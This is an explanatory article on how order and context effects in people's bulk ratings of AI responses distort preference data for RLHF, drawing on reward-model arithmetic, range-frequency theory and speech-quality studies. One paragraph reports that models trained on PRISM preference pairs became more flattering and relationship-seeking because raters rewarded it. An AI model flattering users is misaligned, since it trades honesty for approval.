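# Order and Context Effects When People Rate Many AI Responses in One Session

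## How ratings from one session become preference data

A context effect is any change in a response's rating that comes from the other responses a person rates in the same sitting, or session, or from the response's place among them. These effects matter because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' responses, and people tend to give those ratings in bulk. One participant may rate several dozen responses in a session.

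The best-known use of such opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. AI systems now supply much of this feedback, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. They publish little about how they collect it, so most of what outsiders know comes from academic datasets.

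For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not tie later scores to earlier ones. The project gathered 68,371 ratings, roughly 45 per person, and the task took 70 minutes on average, including an opening survey. Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings to simple choices partly because researchers can turn ratings into a ranking later, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that rating takes more effort, adds noise, and produces numbers that are harder to compare between people.

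### A session of 40 responses

In the simpler version used here as a running example, each participant rates 40 AI responses from 0 to 100, one at a time. The 40 consist of two responses to each of 20 prompts. They appear in a single sequence, so the two responses to a prompt may be far apart, and the participant never compares them directly. Afterwards, the team looks up both ratings for each prompt and marks the higher-rated response as preferred. The session yields up to 20 of these preference pairs for training or testing a model.

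The example is close to real practice. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), every participant rated both responses to each of 20 prompts on sliders that hid the numbers, though the two responses to a prompt appeared one after the other. Participants who read the responses as text took 27 minutes on average.

Teams turn ratings into pairs in different ways. When a prompt has several responses, Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the highest-rated one with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a study that formed pairs among five research hypotheses rated by the same scientist and left out ties. Even with exact ties left out, a rule that always prefers the higher-rated response records some preferences where the rater had none. Broukhim and colleagues also asked their participants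 directly which response they preferred, and when those who read the text called it a tie, their two ratings still differed by 3.3 points on average.

### What a reward model learns from a pair

The second model in RLHF, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Its usual form rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model gives the chance that a person prefers A as

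P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data more probable. Each pair raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, and the change is largest when the current scores favor the wrong response. Lambert notes that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the resulting score as an absolute measurement.

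Converting ratings into pairs discards the size of each difference. Ratings of 95 and 20 produce the same label as ratings of 71 and 70. The labels keep only the direction of each difference and, over many similar pairs, the share going each way. If 68% of the labels favour A, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 0.68/0.32, or about 0.75. At 50%, the gap is zero.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with the PRISM ratings in *PRISM-X*, then invited 530 of the original participants back two years later for blind conversations with the resulting models. People preferred the models trained on PRISM pairs to the generic starting model. Those models had also become wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user, all of which participants had rewarded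 in the short run. Training picks up patterns in ratings that nobody intended to teach, whether they come from the responses or from the session.

### What a rating contains

It helps to split each rating into four parts:

rating = quality + session offset + context effect + noise.

Quality here means the average rating a response would get over many participants and many arrangements of the session. This definition is convenient, but the average isn't necessarily right. The session offset is how much all ratings in a session shift up or down together, for example because the participant is strict or in a good mood. The context effect is the shift in a particular response's rating due to its position in the session and the responses around it. Noise is all remaining variation, including differences in taste between participants.

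Now subtract the rating of B from the rating of A, with both from the same session:

difference in ratings = difference in quality + difference in context effects + difference in noise.

Forming pairs within a session cancels each participant's personal offset. If a strict participant takes 15 points off every rating, 70 and 60 become 55 and 45, and the preference label stays the same. This advantage is lost when one participant rates response A and another rates response B. On a subset of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues estimated the variance between people who rated text at 171, which means that personal offsets typically differ from the average by about 13 points.

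A context effect cancels in the same way only if it is equal for both responses, and there is usually no reason to expect that. Suppose A has a quality of 70 and B of 60, but A follows an outstanding answer and loses 5 points by comparison, while B follows a poor one and gains 3. The expected ratings are then 65 and 63. Subtracting them gives A a lead of 2 points instead of 10, because the 8-point difference in context effects remains.

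### When the worse response wins

How much a context difference distorts the preference data depends on the noise in the ratings. If each rating has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points. With a true gap of 10 points and no context difference, the better response gets the higher rating about 68% of the time. A context difference of 8 points against the better response reduces the expected gap to 2 points and the probability to about 54%. A context difference of 12 points makes the expected gap −2 points and reduces the probability to about 46%.

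The last case differs from the other two because adding raters, the usual remedy for noisy labels, makes a wrong result more likely if they all see the same order and it affects them in the same way. The table shows the chance that the better response gets the higher average rating, and the score gap that a reward model would fit to labels from single raters.

| Context difference against the better response | 1 rater | 25 raters | 100 raters | Fitted score gap |
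|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.76 |
| 8 points | 54% | 68% | 83% | 0.15 |
| 12 points | 46% | 32% | 17% | −0.15 |

The expected winner changes once the context difference exceeds the true gap. With a context difference of 8 points, it takes 25 raters to match one unaffected rater. At 12 points, the average converges on the wrong answer, and each additional rater makes that answer look more certain.

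The 12-point context difference does much less harm if it varies from person to person. If it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 12 points, it acts as extra noise. The better response then wins about 66% of single comparisons instead of 68%, and adding raters helps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general rule for shared shifts. If a fraction f of the labels come from conditions that shift the probability of a preference by δ, the overall probability moves by f × δ, however many labels there are. In the running example, the 12-point difference shifts the probability by −22 percentage points, so if half the raters see the harmful order and the other half see a neutral one, the better response wins about 57% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed the rule for psychological strain among raters, whose effect they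 hypothesize but do not measure, but the arithmetic holds for any shared shift. They also calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to a reward model's fitted score gap. This is trivial for one pair, but it gives a style of answer a steady advantage if it recurs across a whole class of prompts.

When 20 unrelated prompts are rated in one fixed order, some context effects will work in opposite directions, so a reward model trained on many pairs may average out part of the error. This averaging doesn't happen if context is correlated with the type of response, as when one model's answers always come second.

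The assumed 15 points of noise is probably too low. For the text ratings of the 30-prompt subset, Broukhim and colleagues report a leftover variance of 470, which is a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that figure, the three chances for a single rater become 63%, 53% and 47%. The context differences of 8 and 12 points are illustrations, and they are larger than the order effect in that experiment, where the response shown second gained about 2.6 points. An effect of that size would lower the 68% chance only to about 64%. It would still reverse the expected result wherever the better response came first and led by less than 2.6 points. Given the spread of quality in the same subset, that would be perhaps one pair in ten.

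### Where context effects come from

Four features of a session can produce order and context effects. The set of responses matters because people judge each one against the range and ranking of those they have seen, which range-frequency theory formalizes. The preceding response can shift the next rating away from its own (contrast) or toward it (assimilation). The start of the session matters because participants have not yet settled what a 50 or an 80 means, and their first ratings can influence later ones. The length of the session matters because participants may become less careful and their standards may drift. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences among the field's open questions.

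### Changed impressions and changed use of the scale

A participant may give a lower rating because they have come to like the response less, or because they like it just as much but now use the slider differently. For example, someone who rated an early answer 95 and then saw a much better one has little room left at the top of the scale. They may start rating good answers 75 without thinking any worse of them.

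In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the following texts lower subjectivity scores. It is hard to tell whether those texts seemed more objective to the annotator or whether the annotator had begun to save high scores for extreme cases. The word "sensitive" suggests the first explanation, but the remark is one person's recollection.

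Reversals are better evidence that context changes a person's impression of an item and not only their use of the scale. A change in scale use can shift or stretch the numbers, but within any one context the item a person likes more still gets the higher number. So if two items swap places between contexts, and scale use is steady within each, the impression must have changed. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* cites reversals of this kind in earlier experiments on similarity and attractiveness, and concludes that context does sometimes alter how people represent the things they judge. A reversal within a single session is weaker evidence, because the participant's use of the scale may have changed between the first answer and the second.

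The right remedy depends on whether earlier answers changed how the participant uses the scale or changed the preference itself. If only the use of the scale changed, the ratings no longer reflect the preference accurately. The team can correct them if it can estimate the change, or it can show the participant the two answers side by side and ask which is better. If a run of long, detailed answers has made a short answer seem inadequate, the participant may reject the short one in a direct comparison too. Rescaling cannot recover the earlier opinion, because the rating accurately reflects the new one. The team then has to change what people see before they judge, or average over many different arrangements of the answers. It also has to decide which impression it wants to measure, given that people who ask a chatbot a question have usually not just read 39 other answers.

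## Choosing which responses share a session

People rate a response partly by comparing it with the others they see, so an average response can score higher among weak responses than among strong ones. The standard account of this comparison is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. It describes a rating as a compromise between where a response falls between the worst and best the person has seen and how it ranks among all of them.

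### The range principle and the frequency principle

According to the range principle, people match the two ends of the scale to the worst and best items in the set and divide the space between them evenly. An item's range value is then

R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min),

where s is the item's quality as the person perceives it, s_min is the quality of the worst item and s_max that of the best. The worst item has an R of 0 and the best an R of 1.

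According to the frequency principle, people use every part of the scale equally often. Only rank then matters, and an item's frequency value is the share of the other items that it beats:

F = (number of items below it) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of items in the set. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, combines the two in a weighted average:

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1, so 100 × J gives the position on a 100-point slider. The weight w ranges from 0, where only the rank counts, to 1, where only the range counts. Experimental estimates of w are often near 0.5, though w rises when the presentation draws attention to the extremes.

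Suppose five responses have perceived qualities of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100. Under the range principle alone, their ratings equal those values. Under the frequency principle alone, the ratings are evenly spaced at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. With w = 0.5, the ratings are 0, 17.5, 35, 52.5 and 100. The four weaker responses now span 52.5 points instead of 30, and the gap between them and the best response shrinks from 70 points to 47.5.

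In a session of 20, a response exactly halfway between the worst and the best has an R of 0.5, whatever the other 17 are like. It ranks above 14 of the 19 others when most responses in the session are weak, but above only 5 when most are strong.

| Session | R | F | Rating if w = 0.5 | Rating if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 0.50 | 0.74 | 62 | 55 |
| Mostly strong | 0.50 | 0.26 | 38 | 45 |

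Both rows have the same response, the same best response, and the same worst response. Changing only the mix of other responses moves the response's rating by about 24 points at w = 0.5 and by 9 or 10 points at w = 0.8.

Experiments have found shifts of this size. Parducci lists ten experimental comparisons in which people rated an item near the middle of the range, once in a set with mostly low values and once in a set with mostly high ones. The item always scored lower among the high values. The difference was 11% of the scale for sums of money, 19% for the pleasantness of faces, 20% for the number of dots in a pattern and 31% for the sweetness of lemonade. In one experiment with plain numbers, it reached 42%.

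### Why session averages mislead

The formula has a less obvious consequence for the average rating in a session. If no items tie, the average of F is always 0.5, because somebody has to come first and somebody last. The average judgment is therefore

average J = 0.5 + w × (average R − 0.5).

A stronger set of responses raises the session's average rating, but only by a fraction w of the real difference. Suppose a team rates two models in separate sessions, with the same best and worst responses in both. If one model's responses have an average range value of 0.6 and the other's 0.4, the average ratings at w = 0.5 are 55 and 45, so half of the 20-point difference has disappeared. If the best and worst responses also differ between sessions, the remaining 10 points can disappear too.

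Parducci tested the prediction with a card game in which people won small sums and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents a turn, mostly near the top of that range. Another won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a turn, yet average satisfaction was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. With w = 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

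He then calculated the effect of replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins. The range value of 21 cents would fall from 1 to about 0.69, the values of the other sums would also fall, and predicted average satisfaction would drop from 4.5 to 4.0. In a rating session, a few excellent responses could similarly lower the ratings of all the others.

### Moral acts and squares

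Parducci applied the idea to moral judgment in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968). Participants rated how wrong various acts were, including poisoning a neighbor's dog whose barking bothers you. Those who rated it among mild offenses, such as stealing a towel from a hotel, judged it worse than those who rated it among grave ones, such as using guns on striking workers.

This example doesn't separate the two principles. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had 81 students rate 16 of Parducci's acts on a nine-point scale. Poisoning the dog was rated worst, at about 8, while stealing hotel towels scored just under 3. Poisoning the dog is therefore at or near the extreme in a list of everyday wrongs, so adding armed attacks on strikers lowers both its range value and its rank. The milder rating may also reflect a change in how people used the scale rather than in how wrong they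 thought the act was.

Experiments with squares are cleaner because the experimenter can keep the smallest and largest sizes the same and change only how often each size appears. In Parducci's list, comparisons of this general kind moved the rating of a medium-sized square by 16% to 26% of the scale. In their 1986 experiments, Parducci and Wedell also varied the rating scale. The mix of squares affected ratings more when people chose among a few categories than when they used a 100-point scale.

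That is a reason to prefer the slider in the running example to a five-star scale, and the last column of the table suggests how much it might help. But the slider won't eliminate the problem. MUSHRA, a standard test of audio quality, asks listeners to score several versions of a recording together on a scale from 0 to 100. Although the set includes a hidden undamaged original and one or more deliberately degraded versions, experimenters have shifted scores by up to 22% of the scale by changing the mix of the other recordings. Taking verbal labels off the slider probably won't help much. In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski gave more than 120 untrained listeners two heavily skewed mixes, on scales with and without labels, and found that the mix distorted the scale more than the labels did.

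Parducci and Wedell also concluded that only about the last 12 stimuli serve as the context for a judgment. If this holds for AI responses, a person rating response 35 compares it mainly with responses 23 to 34, so the mix of responses in each run of about 12 matters more than the mix in the full session.

### What the mix does to preference pairs

Under range-frequency theory, when two responses are rated in the same context, the better one has the higher R and the higher F, so it also has the higher J. Changing the mix of other responses can't by itself reverse this order, but it can change the size of the gap and therefore the chance that noise will reverse it.

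The guarantee fails when the two responses come from different sessions. If a slightly better response is in the table's mostly strong session and a slightly worse one is in the mostly weak session, the worse one can score around 20 points higher at w = 0.5. Keeping both responses to a prompt in one session avoids this and also cancels the participant's personal offset.

It can also fail within a session if the 12-item rule is right. Suppose response A has a range value of 0.55 and response B has 0.50, and the participant remembers the session's extremes but ranks each response only against the previous 12. A follows a run of strong responses and ranks above 4 of its 12, while B follows a run of weak ones and ranks above 8. At w = 0.5, A is rated 44 and B 58. At w = 0.8, the ratings are closer, but B is still rated higher, at 53 to A's 51.

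A balanced session can still contain such stretches by chance. For a middling response in a randomly ordered session of 40, the number of weaker responses among the previous 12 averages 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. This variation adds a scatter of about 6 points to the rating at w = 0.5 and 2.4 points at w = 0.8. Both are small compared with the 15 points of ordinary noise assumed earlier, and the scatter averages out over participants if each gets a different random order. If all participants saw the same order, they would share the same error, and averaging would not remove it.

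### Ratings of synthetic speech

The best test of the range effect on machine output comes from synthetic speech, where researchers usually ask listeners to rate one clip at a time from 1 to 5 and average the results. Engineers call the effect "range-equalizing bias" because listeners use the whole scale however good or bad the clips are. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started from an old listening test of 187 systems and ran new tests on smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. No listener took part in more than one of the new tests.

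In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When new listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many ratings of 1. The score of the system that came last in this smaller group fell by 1.28 points, about a third of the scale's range. This was the largest drop Cooper and Yamagishi found, and they suspect that the system's original score was unreliable. But each of the other three tests also had a system whose score fell by between 0.89 and 1.11 points.

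Listeners only partly adjusted their ratings to the range of systems they heard. Those who heard only the best systems still gave more high ratings than low ones. They evidently brought some standard of their own, from a lifetime of hearing speech. Ratings of the strongest systems hardly changed, and the largest gain was 0.15 points.

For preference data, the more useful result concerns how well each test could tell the top 11 systems apart. They form 55 possible pairs.

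| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Pairs of top systems with a significant difference | Rank correlation with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 304 | 2 | – |
| 93 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 |

Extra data can't explain the pattern, since the test of 93 systems separated more pairs than the original with fewer than half the ratings per system. Some of the increase might come from the statistics, because the usual correction for multiple comparisons gets stricter as a test includes more systems. Still, the simplest explanation is that raters scored the good systems close together at the top of the scale when poor systems were in the same test. The correlations fell, but the systems that changed places were ones the original test had not reliably separated. The two pairs that differed significantly in the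 original test kept their order.

Automatic raters have the same difficulty. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024 (2024)*, a competition for models that predict listeners' scores, used ratings from the narrower tests to see whether the models could rank top systems. Several teams beat the organizers' baseline, but according to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), the models did significantly worse than the original human ratings. The organizers treated the task as outside the models' training domain because the listening tests were new, even though the clips came from a familiar collection. A reward model trained on sessions full of easy comparisons could plausibly have the same trouble ranking two excellent answers.

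In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners score speech codecs, which compress and reconstruct recordings, one at a time beside a fixed poor version and a fixed clean one. When they replaced only the poor version with a better one, the codecs' scores fell, as the range principle predicts. Listeners also separated three of the four codecs more clearly. They separated the best two less clearly, which Lechler and Balić attributed to the contrast with the very clean recording.

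Range-frequency theory can't explain one of the results if each codec has one fixed perceived quality. The codec Stablecodec scored above another codec, ESC, with the better comparison item but below it with the worse one, and a repeat of the test confirmed the second ranking. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular kind of damage in the worse item affected how listeners heard the codecs, but Stablecodec also scored below ESC in a test without that side-by-side comparison, so the cause is still unclear.

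### How far the results carry over to text

The theory has held up well beyond the squares and dots typical of laboratory studies. The effect also appears when people judge money and moral acts, which have no obvious sensory scale. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) extended the theory to social judgments and attributed the effect to how people turn a private impression into a number. On that view, the participant's opinion is unchanged, and a team that knew the mix of responses in the session could in principle recover it.

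People weigh the many qualities of a text differently, whereas everyone agrees which of two squares is larger. One participant may rank 40 responses mainly by accuracy and another by warmth, so the same session can contain mostly strong responses for the first participant and mostly weak ones for the second. A team can balance a session for the average participant, but not for every participant.

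Balancing a session by a feature such as length does not necessarily balance it by quality. In Parducci's experiment, photographs of faces ranged from unfriendly to very friendly, but people found an intermediate expression the most pleasant for a first meeting. The theory fitted their ratings once he ordered the faces by preference rather than by friendliness. Length may well work the same way in AI responses, with people preferring an intermediate length. The R and F in the formula therefore have to be based on what people value rather than on length.

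The mix can also distort conclusions about why people prefer some responses. Mellers and Birnbaum warn that an experimenter can create or reverse an apparent interaction between two attributes by changing the distribution of items. Suppose a friendly tone seems to add 15 points to correct answers but only 5 to wrong ones. Participants may care more about tone when the answer is correct, or the session may have contained many correct answers of similar quality, so that a small improvement moved a response ahead of many others.

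It is also uncertain which responses a person treats as comparable. After a recipe, a legal explanation and a poem, a participant may judge the next poem against the earlier poem, against all three responses, or against every poem they have read. Comparing it with every poem they have read would weaken the effect of the session, as the listeners' experience of speech seems to have done. Answers to prompts on very different subjects might therefore affect each other's ratings less than 40 answers to similar questions would.

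Experiments in which people rate AI text in deliberately different mixes are hard to find, but there is one with AI models as the raters. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment (2026)* compared a model's ratings of the same answer when it appeared alongside correct answers and alongside wrong ones. Mistral-7B rated the answer higher alongside correct answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and on two other benchmarks. On those other two, Gemma and Llama rated it lower alongside correct answers. Range-frequency theory predicts only the lower ratings. A team that mixes AI ratings with human ones can't assume that the same context shifts both in the same direction, though these results don't show how people would rate the answers.

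For people, then, we can reasonably predict the direction of the effect on text but can only guess its size. For ratings on a slider, a size between the values in the first table's two columns seems plausible. A team could measure it cheaply by placing the same ten middling responses in a mostly weak session for half its participants and a mostly strong one for the rest.

### Giving every session the same mix

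The obvious defense against context effects is to give every session the same distribution of quality. Each rating still depends on the other responses in the session, but their overall quality is now roughly the same for every participant. This makes it much easier to justify rescaling each session by its own average and spread, as z-scores do, because a difference between session averages is then more likely to come from the participant than from the responses.

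To give every session a similar mix of strong and weak responses, a team can use stratified sampling, which requires a rough quality score for each response before the ratings are collected. The scores can come from an existing reward model or a quick pilot with a few raters. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts with two responses each, to be divided into 50 sessions of 20 prompts. The team averages the two scores for each prompt, sorts the prompts by that average, and cuts the list into five bands of 200. Each session then gets four random prompts from every band, and the two responses to a prompt stay together. Prompts with the same average can still differ in how far apart their two scores are, so it's worth checking that the best and worst responses aren't concentrated in a few sessions.

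Banding is only modestly better than assigning prompts to sessions at random. If a session's 40 responses are drawn at random from the same pool, the share of the others that a middling response beats varies with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. That moves its rating by about 4 points at w = 0.5 and 1.6 points at w = 0.8. With a prior score that correlates at 0.7 with perceived quality, banding reduces the 4 points to a little over 3. Teams that form pairs only within sessions gain even less, because an uneven mix tends to move both responses' ratings in the same direction.

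The serious danger is that nobody chooses which responses share a session. Responses often arrive in batches, by model version or by topic, and software that serves them in order of arrival will fill one session with an old model's answers and the next with a new one's. Random assignment from the full pool removes most of that problem, and bands remove some of the rest. However, drawing from the full pool means that rating can't start until the last batch has arrived.

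The prior score brings a milder risk. If a reward model overrates long answers, it will put some poor long ones in the top band, and sessions that look balanced won't be. This leaves more unevenness but doesn't directly add the reward model's preferences to the human ratings. Filling quotas changes the data more. A team whose pool contains few bad responses may collect more of them to fill the lowest band, and the final dataset will then have a larger share of easy pairs than ordinary model output would provide.

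### How much range to include

Random assignment protects the range less well, because the range depends only on the best and worst responses. If one response in 50 is very bad, a random session of 40 has a 45% chance of containing none. A response of quality 50 has a range value of 0.5 in a session that runs from 0 to 100, but 20/70, or 0.29, in a session that runs from 30 to 100. Its rating drops by about 11 points at w = 0.5 and about 17 at w = 0.8. A finer scale may weaken the effect of rank, but by the same formula it makes ratings shift more when the extremes change.

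Each session should include at least one clearly good response and one clearly bad one, of about the same quality in every session, so that participants can apply the rating scale to the same range of quality. Practice items can show them that range before the first real rating. Two such responses make up 5% of a 40-response session.

The larger problem is that one very bad response compresses the differences between the others' ratings. Suppose 20 responses range in quality from 60 to 90. Response A has a quality of 80 and response B has a quality of 74, with three others between them. At w = 0.8, the expected gap between their ratings is about 20 points. If the team adds a response with a quality of 0, the range triples and the gap shrinks to about 9 points. With 15 points of noise in each rating, the chance that A gets the higher rating falls from 83% to 67%, and the team would have to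 average ratings from nearly five raters to get back to 83%. At w = 0.5, the gap shrinks only to 13 points and the chance falls to 74%.

This calculation assumes the noise stays at 15 points when the scale stretches. If the noise came entirely from uncertainty about quality, it would shrink along with the gap and the team would lose nothing. But noise from unsteady placement of the slider doesn't shrink. Cooper and Yamagishi's listeners found far fewer differences among good systems when bad ones were present, which suggests at least part of the loss is real.

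The bad response should therefore be no worse than the purpose requires. In the same example, using a bad response with a quality of 40 instead of 0 leaves a gap of about 14 points at w = 0.8 and a 74% chance of the right result. Lechler and Balić likewise recommend comparison items that closely bound the quality a team expects to see. A page of gibberish shows participants clearly what the bottom of the scale means, but it also leaves less of the scale for separating a decent answer from a slightly better one. A spectacular answer leaves less room near the top, where a developer choosing between two recent models most needs the detail.

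Teams should also avoid telling raters which responses are there to mark the ends of the scale. Audio researchers call their deliberately poor items "anchors", a sense unrelated to the anchoring of later ratings on early ones. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of audio-quality ratings, one group of listeners gave substantially lower scores to recordings with the high frequencies removed when these served as anchors than when they appeared among others of the same type. The study attributes this to training that had mentioned anchors explicitly. The surrounding recordings also differed, which may explain part of the gap, but there is no downside to leaving the word out.

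### Wide sessions and narrow ones

A team needs sessions with a wide range of quality to catch terrible responses or to place many models on one scale. A narrow range is better for finding out which of two good models gives better answers, as Cooper and Yamagishi recommend. They also warn that a narrow session can make a trivial difference look large and give a good system a poor score. Exaggerated differences are fairly harmless for ordinary preference pairs, because the label records only which response was better. They become harmful if the team later uses the size of the gap, for instance to give some pairs more weight in training. Because a good system can score poorly in a narrow session, scores from narrow and wide sessions can't be compared.

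A project can run both kinds of session, first wide ones to sort the pool roughly and then narrow ones to compare the responses near the top. The scores from the first round serve as the prior scores for the second. This requires a second round of recruitment, and a good response that raters underrate in the first round may never reach the narrow sessions.

Any mix of responses becomes outdated as models improve. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which three speech systems from 2013 scored a full point lower when listeners rated them alongside four modern ones. The three stayed in the same order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Published scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but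 Cooper and Yamagishi think stronger competition may be part of the reason. A team that collects ratings for several years can keep the old mix, which keeps ratings comparable but leaves the best new responses bunched at the top of the scale. Or it can update the mix, which changes what a score of 80 means, and include some old responses in the new sessions to measure that change.

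## How the previous response shifts the next rating

Range-frequency theory considers earlier responses together, regardless of their order. But the response a participant has just rated can have an extra influence on the next rating, through contrast or assimilation. Both can affect the same rating, because contrast depends on the previous response itself and assimilation depends on the number the participant gave it.

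### Two opposite shifts in one rating

To separate the two effects, psychologists use a regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to a rating while holding the others fixed. Jesteadt, Luce and Green proposed a version in 1977 for judgments of loudness. Applied to quality, it becomes

rating = constant + b × quality + c × previous rating + d × previous quality + error.

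A positive c means that ratings move toward the previous rating. A negative d means that they move away from the previous item.

Suppose c is 0.2 and d is −0.2, and the average response has a quality of 60 and gets a rating of 60. Three participants see a response with a quality of 80 and rate it 60, 80 and 100. The table shows how this shifts their ratings of the next response.

| Rating given to the previous response | Pull toward that rating | Push away from its quality | Total shift |
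|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 80 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| 100 | +8 | −4 | +4 |

The average shift is zero, although two of the three ratings moved by 4 points. The shifts after a poor response would also average zero. So the raw correlation between the quality of one response and the rating of the next is zero, and a team that checked only this correlation would conclude that order didn't matter. The correlation between successive ratings would still be positive, but it would understate the pull, because high ratings mostly go to good responses, which also push the next rating down.

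The ratings in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) show almost exactly this cancellation. In the first experiment, 25 female students rated the attractiveness of 80 men's faces from 1 to 8, going through the whole set twice in random order. A separate group's average ratings served as the measure of each face's attractiveness. The next rating rose by 0.21 points for every extra point in the previous rating and fell by 0.23 points for every extra point in the previous face's attractiveness. But a face one point more attractive also tended to get a rating 1.09 points higher, which raised the next rating by about 0.23 points (1.09 × 0.21). On average, then, the previous face's attractiveness made practically no difference to the next rating.

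In standard deviations, the coefficients were +0.21 for the pull and −0.11 for the push. The pull appeared in 24 of the 25 participants and the push in all of them. In a second experiment, 28 students rated how agreeable ringtones sounded, and the coefficients were +0.17 and −0.09.

Drift in how generously a participant rates could produce the same pattern. If a participant rates generously for some stretches and strictly for others, a high rating for an ordinary face suggests a generous stretch, so the next rating will probably be high too, even if the previous face and its rating have no effect on it. Experiments that change what comes before a rating, or how people give it, are therefore better evidence than the two coefficients alone.

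### Standards, anchors and runs

The usual explanation of contrast is that people compare each item with a standard, which the previous item raises or lowers. Huang and colleagues favor a more physical explanation, in which the senses adapt to one face or sound, changing how people perceive the next one.

Assimilation looks more like anchoring, where the participant starts from the previous rating and adjusts too little for the differences between the two items. Participants may also repeat the last rating because they are unsure or because their finger is still near the same key.

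The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a short run should resemble the long-run average, so that after several "yes" answers a "no" seems due. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) cites evidence of it in the decisions of loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires. The fallacy moves an answer away from the previous answer, whereas comparison moves it away from the previous item. The two effects usually predict the same yes-or-no label, but the regression can distinguish them when the answers are ratings. The positive coefficient on the previous rating is evidence against the gambler's fallacy as the main influence.

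Huang and colleagues tried to isolate the causes. When participants spoke their ratings aloud instead of pressing a key, the pull fell from 0.21 to 0.16, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, so repeated finger movements may contribute a little. When participants saw other people's average rating of each face after giving their own, the pull shrank to 0.14 and the push to 0.07. Huang and colleagues describe the push as eliminated, although it was still just significant by their own test.

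Their last experiment alternated faces with ringtones. Participants' ratings of a face still shifted toward the number they had just given a ringtone, by 0.07 standard deviations, and the shift from faces to ringtones was 0.06. The previous item's own quality, meaning a ringtone's agreeableness or a face's attractiveness, had no effect on the next rating. Ringtone ratings did show contrast with the ringtone two places back (−0.08), but the equivalent effect for faces was −0.04 and not significant. So numbers seem to carry over between unlike things, while contrast needs items that people can compare.

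Huang and colleagues take this as support for sensory adaptation, but people may also see no point in comparing a face with a ringtone. The quality of a paragraph leaves no visual or auditory aftereffect, so sensory adaptation gives little reason to expect contrast between AI responses. If raters instead compare each response with a standard, contrast would be expected whenever two responses seem to serve the same purpose.

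An earlier experiment by Pegors and colleagues (2015), which Huang and colleagues describe, is harder to explain by drift. Participants alternated between rating how dark one person's hair was and how attractive the next person was. A high hair-darkness rating raised the next attractiveness rating (assimilation), even though it didn't measure attractiveness. An attractive face lowered the next attractiveness rating (contrast), even though participants had rated only that person's hair. Showing the previous face for longer strengthened the contrast but not the assimilation.

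### Photographs people like

In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, Chang, Kim and Cho (2017) directly controlled which kind of photograph came first. They chose 90 artistic photographs, of which an earlier group had liked 30, disliked 30 and found 30 neutral. Sixteen students then rated the photographs in pairs, from −3 for "do not like at all" to 3 for "like very much". Each neutral photograph appeared twice, once after a liked photograph and once after a disliked one.

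Participants rated the same neutral photograph 0.14 standard deviations higher when it followed a liked one. In a second group of 16, who rated faces, the difference was 0.23. If a participant's ratings on a 100-point slider have a standard deviation of 25 points, these differences are about 4 and 6 points. When a third group could answer only "prefer" or "do not prefer", the effect persisted but was only a few percentage points.

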